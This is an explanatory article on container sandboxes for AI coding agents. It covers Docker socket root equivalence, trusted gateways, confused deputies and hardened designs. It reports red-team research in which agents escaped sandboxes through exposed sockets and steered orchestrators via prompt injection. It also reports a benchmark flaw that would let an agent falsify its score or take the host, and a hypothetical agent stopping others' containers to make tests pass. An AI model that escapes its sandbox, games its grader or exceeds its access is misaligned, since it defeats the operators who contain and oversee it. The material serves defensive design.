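# The security of container sandboxes for AI agent code: the Docker socket, trusted gateways and what can be done about them

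## What a container sandbox for agent code consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has other software (a tool) carry it out, and reads the result. The most useful tool for agents that write software is a command line, which lets them install packages, compile programs, run tests and start servers. On a developer's own machine, those commands would run with all the developer's permissions. The usual precaution is to run them in a container, a group of processes that the operating system kernel gives a restricted view of files, the network and other processes. The physical or virtual machine that runs the container is called the host.

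The container is only part of the sandbox. Programs outside it create it, pass commands into it, fetch things from the network for it, and hold the passwords that the agent needs but should not see. Following a single command is the easiest way to see what these programs do. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application, and the agent starts by running the project's tests.

### From the model to the daemon

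The model cannot run the tests itself and can only produce text that names a tool and a command, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, which describes OpenAI's hosted containers. The agent program, often called a harness, sends the conversation to the model, receives the proposed command and passes it on for execution. One user request can lead to many commands, possibly hundreds according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and few people will read that many closely before approving them.

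Designs differ in where the agent program runs. OpenAI's *Architecture* documentation separates the harness, which OpenAI hosts, from the environment where commands run, which may be a Docker container. In the configurations that Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* covers, the agent program runs inside the container. If the agent program shares the container with the code it runs, that code may be able to read the agent's settings, its conversation and any key it holds.

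The next component is the orchestrator, the program that starts containers, forwards commands to them and collects the output. One example is the older runtime of OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. According to its documentation, the backend takes a base image (a read-only template for a container) from the user, builds a new image with a small server added, and launches a container from it. The server opens a shell, then receives actions from the backend over HTTP and returns "observations". The current version still recommends running an agent server inside a Docker container. It can also run that server as an ordinary process on the host, which OpenHands' *Overview* labels "unsafe, but fast".

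An orchestrator that uses Docker asks the Docker daemon to create the container. The daemon is a background program that normally runs as root, the Linux user with full privileges. It accepts ordinary HTTP requests, which make up the Engine API. When a person types a `docker` command, the Docker client translates it into such a request. Docker notes that many other applications use the same API, so an orchestrator can also send requests directly. According to p0intman's tutorial *Client server architecture*, the daemon then delegates to two lower-level programs. It calls on containerd, which manages the life of each container, and containerd calls runc, which makes the system calls that create the container.

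The requests normally reach the daemon through the Docker socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. This type of socket is an entry in the file system that programs on the same machine use to exchange data, and file permissions determine who can open it. Early versions of Docker listened on a local network port instead. Docker dropped that default in version 0.5.2 because the port was open to cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor didn't intend. Administrators can still open a network port, but Docker insists that they secure it with encryption and certificates. Docker also warns that a firewall that blocks other machines from the port may leave it open to containers on the host. Because the socket has a path like any file, an administrator can also make it visible inside a container, and whoever can open it can in effect act as root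 on the host.

According to Docker, the daemon handles the request in a fixed order. It fetches the image if the host has no copy, creates the container, adds a writable layer on top of the image, connects the container to a network and starts the first process. Unless the request specifies otherwise, the new container can reach outside networks through the host's connection.

### What the kernel restricts

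A running container is a set of ordinary Linux processes with extra restrictions. The daemon and its lower-level runtime set these restrictions when they create the container, and the kernel enforces them afterwards. Four mechanisms impose most of the restrictions.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. A container has its own list of processes, its own file system tree and its own network interfaces, so the test run in the example cannot see or stop processes that belong to the host or to other containers.

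Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk I/O a process can use. This keeps a runaway test from using up the resources that other programs on the machine need. Docker points out that control groups do not stop one container from reading or altering another's data.

Capabilities divide the powers of root into separate rights. A web server, for example, can have the right to use a low-numbered port without the others. Docker starts each container with a short list of capabilities and drops the rest, so a process that is root inside a container still cannot, for example, load a kernel module. The process does have the same user ID as root on the host, unless the administrator turns on user namespaces, which map root in the container to an unprivileged user on the host. Docker leaves this feature off by default.

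Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. Linux has several hundred system calls. Docker's default profile blocks about 44 of them, by Anthropic's count, and an operator can supply a stricter profile.

All four mechanisms are part of the host's kernel, which every container on the host shares. A flaw in how that kernel handles a system call could therefore let a test script escape its container. Docker argues that the namespace code is mature because the kernel has had basic namespaces since 2008 and many production systems have used them. That is a fair reason to expect fewer flaws, but it does not reduce the damage a remaining flaw could do. Docker also lists as a main risk that a container's default capabilities and mounts may isolate it incompletely, either alone or in combination with a kernel vulnerability.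 Some sandboxes use a virtual machine instead of a container, or around one, because a virtual machine has its own kernel.

These restrictions also apply only to processes inside the container. The daemon runs outside them, and anyone who can reach the Engine API can use it to create a container with fewer restrictions, or even a privileged container, which has most of its isolation switched off.

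### Files, network and credentials

The container needs the project's files to run its tests, and the orchestrator commonly supplies them through a bind mount, which makes a host directory visible inside the container. An agent with write access to this shared workspace can place code there that later runs on the host, outside the sandbox, without breaking any kernel restriction. Docker's *Isolation layers*, the documentation of a sandbox product that uses virtual machines, lists workspace files that run this way when the user does something routine. Git hooks are scripts that run when a developer commits or pushes, editor settings can start tasks when someone opens the project, and build files run at the next build. Hooks are especially easy to miss because `git diff` does not show them. Docker advises users to review these files first, as they would a contribution from a stranger. The orchestrator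 can instead mount the repository read-only and let the agent work on a private copy. This protects the original from changes, but the agent can still read everything in it, including any file of passwords that the developer left there.

The tests may also need a package from the internet, and the agent program needs to reach its model. An operator can leave the container's network open, or can cut it off and provide a gateway, which is a service outside the container that carries out the agent's requests, such as calls to a model, a tool or a package registry. In one configuration that Anthropic recommends, the container has no outside network and can connect only through a socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy allows connections only to listed destinations and records the traffic, but the agent can still send any data to those destinations.

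Most of these services require credentials, commonly a bearer token, which is a secret string that grants the same access to anyone who presents it. A stolen copy therefore works until the token expires or someone revokes it. The token is safest outside the container, and a credential-injecting proxy keeps it there by adding it to a request after the request has left the sandbox. In OpenAI's hosted containers, as Xu and colleagues describe them, the model and the container receive only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only for approved destinations.

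An agent can also reach outside services through an MCP server. This is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling them. In Anthropic's example, an MCP server for Git forwards the agent's request to a proxy on the host, which adds the credentials before contacting the remote repository. It matters a great deal where an MCP server runs. In Docker's sandbox product, local MCP servers that users register through its gateway run on the host, outside the virtual machine, and Docker notes that if one of them starts a container, it uses the host's Docker.

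When the tests finish, their output returns along the same path the command took. In OpenAI's system, the output streams to the model while the command is still running. The model sets an output limit for each command, and if a log is too long, the system keeps the beginning and end and drops the middle. The agent program adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose the next command.

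### Why agent code counts as hostile

The user in this example is honest and wants a bug fixed. A sandbox designer still has to assume that the code in the container may be an attacker's, because the model that wrote it reads material from many other people.

The most direct route is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The material can be a web page, an issue report or the output of a test. Anthropic's example is a README file with unusual instructions that the agent works into its actions. A language model receives its user's request and the README as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data. Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions but still recommends controls that do not depend on the model, such as a network rule that blocks the transfer of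 customer data even if the injection succeeds.

An attacker who compromises a package doesn't need to influence the model. Package managers can run scripts during installation, and a library's code runs when a program loads it. If an attacker has altered one dependency of the web application, an agent that installs the project's requirements as usual runs the attacker's code with all the access the container allows.

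The last case involves no attacker, only an agent that may pursue a legitimate goal in a way nobody intended. Suppose that tests fail because a database is missing, and the agent finds a Docker socket in its container. Starting a database through that socket would help the tests pass, and so would stopping another container that occupies the port the database needs, even if that container belongs to someone else. Anthropic classifies such behaviour as model error. The classification matters little for the design of the sandbox, because a request does the same damage whether or not it was malicious.

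The limits therefore have to come from outside the agent. As Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says, "An LLM deciding its own security boundaries is not a security model." Docker was promoting a product, but the argument does not depend on the product. Anthropic reasonably allows that these limits can be weaker for a developer with a laptop than for a company that processes many customers' data on shared machines.

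### Why agents get Docker, and two ways to provide it

Developers let agents create containers because much of the work requires it. A web application often ships as an image, so testing a change means building the image. Its tests may also need a real database, which the project starts as a second container with Docker Compose, a tool for applications made of several containers. Evaluations of coding agents often give each task its own container. Docker claims that coding agents routinely build and run containers. The company has an interest in this being true, but these tasks are ordinary for human developers too. Tools such as Buildah can build an image without Docker, but they do not start the database.

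Automated build systems met the same problem before agents did, and GitLab's *Use Docker to build Docker images* compares the two usual solutions.

Docker-in-Docker runs a second daemon inside a container. Each job has its own daemon, which manages the containers the job creates, so two jobs can use the same container names without conflict. Builds can be slower because a fresh daemon has no stored layers from earlier builds. The container holding the second daemon has to be privileged. In GitLab's view, this in effect disables the container's security mechanisms and exposes the host to privilege escalation.

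Socket binding bind-mounts the host's Docker socket into the job's container. The container need not be privileged, and no second daemon runs. But the containers that the job creates run on the host as siblings of the job's own container, so their names can clash with those of other containers there. Mount paths refer to the host's filesystem, so a job that tries to mount its own source folder may get an empty directory or the wrong one. A cleanup command that removes every container also removes those of the build system that issued it. GitLab warns, much as it does for Docker-in-Docker, that sharing the daemon in effect disables the container's protections.

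GitLab recommends Docker-in-Docker over socket binding, and its practical advantages may be reason enough to choose it for build jobs. For agent code, however, neither arrangement preserves the original sandbox. Docker-in-Docker removes most of the container's restrictions, although hostile code must still take advantage of that to escape. With socket binding, the code can stay inside an apparently well-restricted container and send the host's daemon a valid request. A private daemon inside a virtual machine avoids both problems but requires running the virtual machine.

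## Which components have to be trusted

The guarantee that code in a container cannot harm the host depends on programs outside the container. These programs are part of the system's trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure is enough to break its security guarantee. John Rushby used the term in 1981 for an operating system's kernel together with its "trusted processes", programs that may break the kernel's access rules because their work requires it. The US Department of Defense made the term standard through its criteria for evaluating computer systems, first published in 1983 and later known as the Orange Book. The department counted hardware and firmware as part of the base, and for its higher ratings required a base small enough to analyse and test.

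Calling a component "trusted" means only that the system's security depends on it. A component is trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it to behave correctly, such as a small code base, a formal proof or long exposure to attackers. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives the example of an intelligence employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because he is in a position to break the system's security, but he is not trustworthy. A month-old gateway that holds the Docker socket is as trusted as the Linux kernel, but there is much less reason to expect it to behave correctly. Testing can make the gateway more trustworthy, but only a design change can remove it from the trusted computing base.

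### The trusted components of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a useful example because its designers wrote down what they trust. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated builds, where they might write missing tests or correct documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that all programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one trust domain, so an agent could read every access token on the machine. Agentic Workflows therefore splits the work between several containers on the runner, the virtual machine that runs the job.

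GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker has taken over the agent's container and can run any code there. It excludes attacks on hardware and cryptography, as well as side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. The security guarantee then depends on the processor, the hypervisor, the kernel, the container runtime and three containers that GitHub calls privileged, meaning that they hold rights the agent lacks. They are not necessarily privileged in Docker's sense.

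One of the three is the firewall, which sets up the network rules and launches the agent's container. The agent's web traffic passes through a proxy called Squid, which checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. GitHub's *Security Architecture* page for the firewall, a separate document with the same title, describes three points of enforcement. Rules inside the agent's container redirect traffic to Squid, Squid checks the domain, and rules on the host drop whatever tries to go around Squid. GitHub argues that an attacker has to defeat all three, which is true for code in the agent's container but not for an attacker who controls Squid. That attacker could send data to any destination, because the host's rules don't restrict traffic from Squid's address. An attacker who controlled the program that launches the containers could do more damage, because it runs as root on the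 runner in GitHub's example and determines which directories and rights the agent's container receives.

The API proxy forwards the agent's requests to the model provider and may hold the provider's key, so that the key stays out of the agent's container. The agent's code can still use the key through the proxy, and GitHub warns that the proxy does not separately check who is calling. An attacker who took over the proxy would get the key, could read every prompt, including any source code in it, and could replace the model's answers. False answers would let the attacker steer the agent, but the design already assumes a hostile agent. GitHub omits the API proxy from its list of components whose flaws could break the isolation between containers. That seems reasonable, because the proxy holds a secret but is not described as having any power over the rest of the machine.

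The MCP gateway gives the agent a single address for all its tools and starts a separate container for each local tool server. It needs the host's Docker socket to start these containers, and GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026) lists the socket mount as a requirement. The gateway also has sole access to the tokens that the tool servers use. Anyone who took control of the gateway would have those tokens and, through the socket, root on the runner. With root, they could also access the API proxy's key and the firewall's rules.

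GitHub identifies one failure that would let traffic escape the firewall's filter, in which someone with root on the runner deletes the host's rules. It accepts this risk because an attacker with root has "already won", each job gets a fresh runner, and the threat model assumes a trusted host. But the gateway can obtain root through the Docker socket, so the firewall's guarantee also depends on the gateway.

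### What configuration and planning can still limit

GitHub describes these components as the lowest of three layers, with configuration as the layer above. Before a workflow runs, a compiler turns the workflow's description into a fixed set of containers, network permissions and tokens. In strict mode the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of allowed domains, and it pins third-party build steps to exact versions. The compiler and the files it reads have to be trusted too, because a mistake in either can give the agent's container a token it should not have.

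Configuration limits the damage from a compromised gateway mainly by withholding credentials and permissions. An attacker cannot steal a token that nobody loaded onto the machine, and a stolen token that can only read one repository still can't read any others. The gateway's own policies can restrict the agent to named repositories, or to content from people with a certain standing in the project, which also reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection. These policies offer less protection against an attacker who controls the gateway, because the gateway enforces them and the attacker can ignore them.

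A sandbox's configuration can also expose too much to the agent. Many coding agents break in a bare container because they need the tools of a normal machine, so GitHub offers a mode that makes the runner's programs visible to the agent. This mode also mounts the runner's home directory, and GitHub warns on its firewall page that the agent can then read SSH keys and cloud credentials stored there.

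The top layer is planning, which divides a workflow into stages. The agent works with read-only permissions, and a program called SafeOutputs stores the changes the agent requests, such as a new pull request, without carrying them out. When the agent has finished, a separate job uses a second AI agent to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. Fixed filters limit the kinds and number of changes, for instance to three pull requests, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A job with write permission applies the result only after these steps. The second agent reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is also exposed to prompt injection. The fixed filters do not have this weakness, but they miss anything their developers did not anticipate.

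GitHub concedes that planning does not protect against an attack if the isolation underneath it fails. An attacker with root on the runner could put anything into the stored output and use every token on that machine. GitHub's hosted runners should still provide some protection because they start each job on a new virtual machine, so the write token and the checks that run in later jobs would be out of the attacker's immediate reach. An organisation that reuses its own machines between jobs cannot count on this protection.

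### Authority as a graph, and the confused deputy

A list of trusted components does not show how an attacker could get from one to the next. A graph does, if each component is a point and an arrow from A to B means that A can make B act. The main paths from the agent in GitHub's system look like this:

```
agent → Squid → allowed internet addresses
agent → API proxy → model provider
agent → Squid → MCP gateway → tool server → GitHub
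agent → Squid → MCP gateway → Docker daemon → host
agent → SafeOutputs → checks → write job → repository
```

When an arrow runs from A to B, A may be able to make B do only some of what B can do. For example, the agent can ask the gateway to call a tool, but the configuration determines which container images the gateway starts. As long as the gateway works correctly, the agent cannot use the fourth path to run a container of its choice.

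Mark Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes a program's permissions, which are what it may do directly, from its authority, which is what it can cause, including through other programs. The agent's permissions in this system are modest. Its authority extends to every component it can reach along a path where an attacker can get each intermediate component to use its rights on the attacker's behalf, either through a flaw or because the component carries out such requests by design. A reviewer who doesn't know which components have flaws should assume that an attacker can use many of them this way.

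On the path to the host, two of the three intermediate components belong to M even without a flaw. Squid has to let the agent connect to the gateway for the tools to work, so operators must put the gateway's address on the list of allowed domains. The Docker daemon carries out a valid request from any program that can open the socket. The third component, the gateway, holds the socket while it interprets messages from a container that GitHub assumes to be hostile. If an attacker can make the gateway send the daemon a request of the attacker's choosing, the agent's authority includes root on the runner. The graph shows only dependencies and doesn't imply that GitHub's gateway has a flaw that would allow this.

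The attacker does not have to take over the gateway for this. A program can misuse its rights while running as written, if it acts on a request from someone who lacks those rights. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had the right to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also let users name a file for debugging output. A user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to make it, and nothing in the request showed that the user lacked that right.

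Hardy's remedy was for the caller to pass the right to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would write the user's output with the user's rights. An agent usually gives a gateway only a name, a path or an address, and the gateway acts on it with its own token or socket. The agent is also a deputy, since it holds rights from its user and may follow instructions from a README file.

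A designer can add a check on one component's access to another or remove that access. A check joins the trusted computing base and can fail, as flaws in Docker's authorization plugins (programs that approve or deny requests to the daemon) have shown. GitHub has removed access in at least one case. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture*, an earlier version of the firewall page, listed the Docker socket among the things the agent could access and explained that the firewall would constrain any containers the agent started. The gateway still has access to the socket, but GitHub's current page no longer lists it for the agent, and the firewall hides the socket from the agent in the mode that exposes the runner's programs.

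### Worker and orchestrator in twelve agent tools

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, looked for paths of this kind in 12 open-source agent tools for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They divided each tool into a worker, which executes commands and is usually a Docker container, and an orchestrator, which runs the agent's loop, holds the keys and starts the workers. They assumed an attacker who controlled only the system the agent was testing, and an operator who resets the worker after each job. They kept each tool's default configuration but turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail.

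The researchers left a program on the target that looked useful for the test, and agents downloaded and ran it in 176 of 180 runs, compromising the worker. These runs covered ten of the tools and six language models. In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test. This rate is probably a poor guide to how ordinary coding agents behave, because a penetration tester has to handle files from a hostile system. But it does support the decision to treat the worker as compromised from the start.

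From the worker, the researchers could reach secrets such as model keys in 11 of the 12 tools. In 10 they could plant code or settings that would survive a reset of the worker. They gained some form of access to the host in 10 tools and could run any code there in 8. Three of these 8 had no sandbox, so the more relevant result for container designs is that they could run any code on the host in 5 of the 9 tools with a sandbox. Seven tools had guardrails meant to block forbidden commands or targets, and all of them failed. The orchestrator checked only the commands that the model proposed, so it did not check what an attacker's program in the worker did directly.

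Some tools ran the worker and orchestrator in the same container, where the worker could read the orchestrator's keys. Others separated them but then reconnected them through a shared directory from which the orchestrator loaded code or settings, or through a shared network on which it accepted commands without authentication. One tool, RedAmon, had a confused deputy vulnerability. A service with access to the Docker socket let any caller on its network supply the address from which it loaded its settings, including which container image to start. The worker could therefore make the service start an image of the worker's choice on the host's network. Pasquini and colleagues recommend authentication and separate networks for such interfaces.

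Several tools also gave the worker extra rights, sometimes including the Docker socket. There was often a reason for this. A port scanner, for example, needs low-level network access that Docker withholds by default. Pasquini and colleagues propose putting the scanner in its own container, which accepts a few fixed options and cannot run arbitrary commands. The general worker would then need no special rights or secrets. It would exchange only commands, output and selected files with the orchestrator, and a proxy outside the worker would filter its traffic.

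The counts come from researchers at Cracken, a company that sells a competing product, and the 12 tools are not a sample of agent systems in general. But the paper identifies the version of each tool and the cause of each escape, so others can check the findings. In one tool, STRIX, the researchers found no reliable way to get the secrets, gain a lasting foothold or reach the host. They did not test their proposed design, which still depends on the orchestrator. The orchestrator keeps the secrets and considerable power over the host, and it has to process whatever the worker sends back.

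### Moving trust into firmware and a second virtual machine

Separate containers on one machine share its kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does not rely on that kernel for security. It assumes that an attacker has already escaped the agent's container and controls the kernel of the virtual machine around it, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping the attacker. In GitHub's design, the compromise of any one of these layers could break the security guarantee.

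Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, meaning that the hardware protects their memory and processor state from the host. The agent runs in one of them, which has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has only a socket device and a file system device, both connected to the second machine, the Airlock VM. Software there checks each request against the user's policy, records it, and opens the real connection or file. It also holds the credentials and substitutes them for placeholders, as the proxy for OpenAI's hosted containers does. Firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, because shared memory could be used to bypass these checks.

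Airlock still uses Docker to start the agent in a container inside the agent's machine, but the daemon is now on the untrusted side. An attacker who takes control of the daemon gets root only in that machine, which the design already treats as untrusted, so the attacker gains nothing useful.

The remaining trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the firmware with the researchers' additions, and everything in the Airlock VM, including a Linux kernel, the policy engines, the code that serves the two devices and the audit service. All of it has to process hostile input correctly, and users have to choose the right policies. This is a substantial amount of software, although the researchers added only 629 lines to the firmware component that manages confidential machines. The main gain is that hostile code can reach only a few narrow interfaces instead of the full set of system calls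 that a shared kernel offers.

The design keeps a copy of the audit log in Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, an external service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker who also compromised the Airlock VM could forge later records but not rewrite earlier ones, except for a few seconds of file accesses and minor network traffic that had not yet reached the ledger. New encrypted web connections wait until the ledger has confirmed their record.

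In a test of 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The overall increase is small because most of the time is spent waiting for the language model. Local work took 33% longer. Data moved through the socket device 51 to 70% more slowly than between two processes in one machine. The external log added another 4% to the total time, mainly because of a delay of about a quarter of a second on each new encrypted connection.

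These figures are estimates because Airlock depends on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, and the researchers could not buy a processor that supports it. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured speed on a development board that imitates the missing hardware protections in software. They based their argument for its security on the design and did not test it by attacking a working system.

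Airlock also leaves open some channels between the agent's machine and a cooperating host, such as the timing of certain device accesses. It does not prevent misuse of services that the policy permits. If the user lets the agent push code to a repository, the Airlock VM will add the real credential even if the code is malicious, because the destination is approved.

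## What access to the Docker socket gives, and how agents get it

Any program that can send requests to an ordinary Docker daemon can gain root on the host the same way GitHub's gateway can. The daemon accepts requests that expose or change the host, so the program does not need to exploit a flaw in it.

### Why the socket amounts to root

In a request to create a container, the caller names an image and a first command, and can also choose the mounts, capabilities, seccomp profile and namespaces. Docker's restrictive defaults apply only to settings the caller leaves out.

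Anyone who can choose a container's mounts can take over the host. Docker explains that the daemon can share a host directory with a container without limiting the container's access rights. In its example, a container has the host's whole file system mounted at `/host` and can alter it without restriction. Unless the administrator has turned on user namespaces, root in that container can therefore change the files that determine who can log in to the host and which programs start when it boots.

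The caller can also ask for a privileged container, which can open the host's devices, including its disks, or for a container that shares some of the host's namespaces. A container that shares the host's process namespace can see the host's processes and, as root, stop them. One that shares the host's network namespace can reach services that accept connections only from the host.

The daemon sets all this up with its own rights, so the restrictions on the caller's container do not prevent it. Even a container with no capabilities and no network can use a mounted socket, because a socket in the file system needs no network interface. A monitor that watches only the agent's container will also miss what happens in the new one.

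By default, the socket's file permissions are the only control on who can use it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends that the socket file belong to root and a group named `docker`, with no access for anyone else. Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon*, a rule from an older industry benchmark, warns that membership of this group gives a user full root rights. Membership should therefore be guarded as carefully as the root password. Developers often join the group to run Docker without typing a password, and an agent that runs directly under their account gets the same access.

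Docker concludes that only trusted users should control the daemon, but it does not consider host mounts a defect. It notes that virtualisation systems also let an administrator share the host's root file system with a virtual machine. That comparison is fair when an administrator makes the request, but less reassuring when the caller is a program that runs code from strangers. Y-Security's *Docker Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's guidance on Docker, equates access to the socket with "unrestricted root access to your host".

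An attacker may not need the host's files, because the Engine API also lets a caller stop other containers, run commands in them and read their settings, which often include passwords. If a gateway keeps the agent's credentials in a separate container under the same daemon, an agent with access to the socket can get them.

Root equivalence applies to an ordinary daemon on Linux. Quarkslab's *Why is exposing the Docker socket a really bad idea?* limits its warning to Linux because Docker Desktop, the edition for developers' computers, manages containers differently on Windows and macOS. There the daemon runs inside a Linux virtual machine, so a caller gets root in that machine, and the damage to the host depends on which folders Docker Desktop shares with the virtual machine. A daemon in rootless mode can give a caller only the rights of the user who runs it.

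The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of test environments in which the institute told frontier models to escape. The models could reliably do so where a Docker socket was exposed, so using one does not require a human expert.

### Why a read-only mount does not help

Some administrators who must give a container the socket mount it read-only, expecting the container to be able to read Docker's state but not change it. The blogger amf3 calls this a popular myth and says that even large projects such as Traefik, a web proxy, get it wrong.

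A process can connect to a socket that is mounted read-only. The read-only option stops the process from deleting or replacing the socket's entry in the file system, but connecting doesn't change the file system. The kernel uses the entry to find the program that is listening, and the two programs then exchange data through the kernel's memory. The kernel does check whether the caller has write permission for the socket file, but the read-only option doesn't change that permission. As amf3 notes, this is how Unix sockets normally behave, and a short Python program can demonstrate it without Docker.

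A request for a privileged container therefore passes through a read-only mount as easily as a request for a list of containers. A security rule from Datadog, a monitoring company, fails any container with the socket mounted, even read-only, because a read-only mount "still allows every call of the API". OWASP's guidance, in Y-Security's copy, also rejects the read-only mount as a solution but says it makes the socket harder to exploit. That seems to overstate its effect, since the option blocks no requests. To make the API itself read-only, a socket proxy has to examine each request and refuse those that would change something.

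Datadog's rule also fails a container that mounts `/`, `/run` or `/var/run`, since these directories contain the socket. A reviewer who searches a configuration only for `docker.sock` would miss these mounts. The rule makes an exception for Datadog's own monitoring images, which mount the socket by design. An operator who accepts the exception adds the monitoring program to the trusted computing base.

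### Sockets that developers mount on purpose

Many agent systems mount the socket because their orchestrator runs in a container and has to create other containers. Coral, whose server runs groups of agents, tells users to mount the host's socket for this reason. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects a language model to messaging services and to tools such as a command line. Its gateway normally runs directly on the host. If users deploy it as a container instead, it uses the host's socket to start the agents' sandboxes beside it, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The same page warns users not to mount the socket into the sandboxes, where hostile code could use it without first tricking the gateway.

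Removing the orchestrator's access to the socket can mean losing sandbox isolation, as in the case of OpenHands, a coding platform. For security reasons, users had asked for a way to run OpenHands in Docker without giving it access to the socket. In January 2026 a contributor, neubig (2026), proposed documentation for doing this with OpenHands' process runtime, which runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes. OpenHands then doesn't need the socket because it creates no second container, but the agent's commands run in the same container as OpenHands itself. The proposed documentation warns users about the lack of sandbox isolation.

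This alternative protects the host better than it protects OpenHands, whose keys and files may now be within reach of hostile code. It could still be a reasonable choice for someone whose main concern is the host. But users may not realise they have this option. OpenHands' *Docker Sandbox*, the guide to the recommended setup, says that the agent can modify any project folder they mount with write access, but does not mention the socket.

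Docker's *Advanced configurations* describes an experimental sandbox feature of Docker Desktop with an option to mount the host's Docker socket in the agent's container, so that the agent could build images, run containers and test multi-container applications. Docker warned that this gave the agent full access to a daemon with root-level privileges and let it see and control every container on the host. It advised users to turn the option on only when they "fully trust the code the agent is working with".

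This condition is hard to meet for an agent that installs packages or reads web pages, even if the developer trusts the repository. Docker has since deprecated the sandbox commands built into Docker Desktop in favour of a separate program. Its current sandboxes use virtual machines, each with its own Docker daemon.

Sometimes a container has access to the Docker socket although its work doesn't require it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular tests of AI agents and found an example in AgentBench. The container that processes agents' answers to AgentBench's database tasks runs as root and mounts the host's Docker socket. It only has to compare the answers with the results of database queries and never has to start a container.

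The mounted socket can be dangerous even when the agent's own commands run outside that container. The program that reads the answers had a separate flaw that could make it execute part of an answer as code. The flaw alone would have let an agent falsify its score, but combined with the socket it could give the agent control of the host. Excessive permissions rarely break a test on their own, so Wang and colleagues rate them by what they add to other flaws. Their checklist for test designers advises against mounting the Docker socket, or any other socket that controls the host, in an agent's environment.

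### How OpenClaw's configuration could admit the socket

A sandbox can also receive the socket because the orchestrator accepts a setting it should have refused. Docker's security documentation advises developers whose web servers create containers to check parameters with special care, so that a malicious user cannot make Docker create arbitrary containers. An orchestrator that creates containers for agents has the same risk.

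OpenClaw lacked these checks until February 2026. When it created a sandbox, it copied fields from its configuration into Docker's arguments without validating them. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), the list of bind mounts could include the Docker socket, and a sample configuration in the project's tests did include it. The configuration could also put a sandbox on the host's network or turn off its seccomp profile and its AppArmor profile (another set of kernel rules limiting what a program may do).

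An attacker first had to influence the configuration. Suwansathit and colleagues give three ways to do this: a malicious plugin, a compromised configuration file, or an agent session that can write to OpenClaw's stored settings. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds a fourth, in which an operator pastes in configuration from an untrusted source. It rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high. NIST's *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists GitHub's assessment, which gives the same score, and classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges.

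The developers had assumed that every setting came from a trusted operator. When a setting does come from the operator, the missing check makes little difference to security, because someone who can configure Docker on a machine can already control that machine. The check would still catch mistakes. But if an agent can write the settings, the assumption is false, and the agent can set the limits of its own sandbox.

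OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15, which rejects dangerous network and profile settings when it validates the configuration and checks the settings again when it prepares the arguments for Docker. A security audit also reports dangerous settings to the operator. For earlier versions, OSV advises operators not to mount system directories or the socket, and to keep the network and kernel profiles restricted. This advice helps operators avoid mistakes, but it does not stop an attacker who can write to the configuration.

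A new 208-line module checks each requested mount path against a list of forbidden ones, including the socket and directories such as `/etc` and `/proc`. It also rejects any parent directory of a forbidden path, since mounting `/run` would also mount the socket. The same location can be written as several different paths, so the module simplifies each path before comparing it, to catch those that reach a forbidden location indirectly through other directories.

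Symbolic links are harder to handle because a path that appears to be inside the project can lead somewhere else. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw finds the deepest part of the path that already exists, follows any links in it, and then checks the resulting path again. It therefore rejects a path that passes through a link to `/var/run`, even if the last part of the path does not exist yet.

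A list of forbidden paths covers only the locations that its developers thought of, and the socket is not always in the usual place. Coral's documentation, for example, gives a different default location on Macs that run Docker through the program Colima. A list of permitted directories is safer because it excludes locations the developers didn't think of. OpenClaw's documentation now describes permitted source directories as well as forbidden ones, and the forbidden list has grown to include common folders for credentials, such as `~/.ssh`.

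Suwansathit and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults, because nothing in OpenClaw stopped a configuration from turning them off. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6, which supports this reading. They count the flaw among 39 security advisories that concern the boundary between container and host, out of 470 filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of the 39, 2 are critical and 14 high severity. These counts reflect the unusual attention OpenClaw attracted as well as the quality of its code, so they do not show how common such flaws are in other agent systems.

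OpenClaw's sandboxing is also off by default, and tools run directly on the host unless the user turns it on. The repair therefore matters only to users who have done so.

### The open port in Docker Desktop

If the Docker daemon listens on a network port, a container can reach the Engine API without a mounted socket. Docker's security documentation now says the daemon will not start if an administrator configures such a port without encryption. OWASP's guidance warns that if the port is unprotected and the machine is connected to the internet, anyone on the internet could use the daemon.

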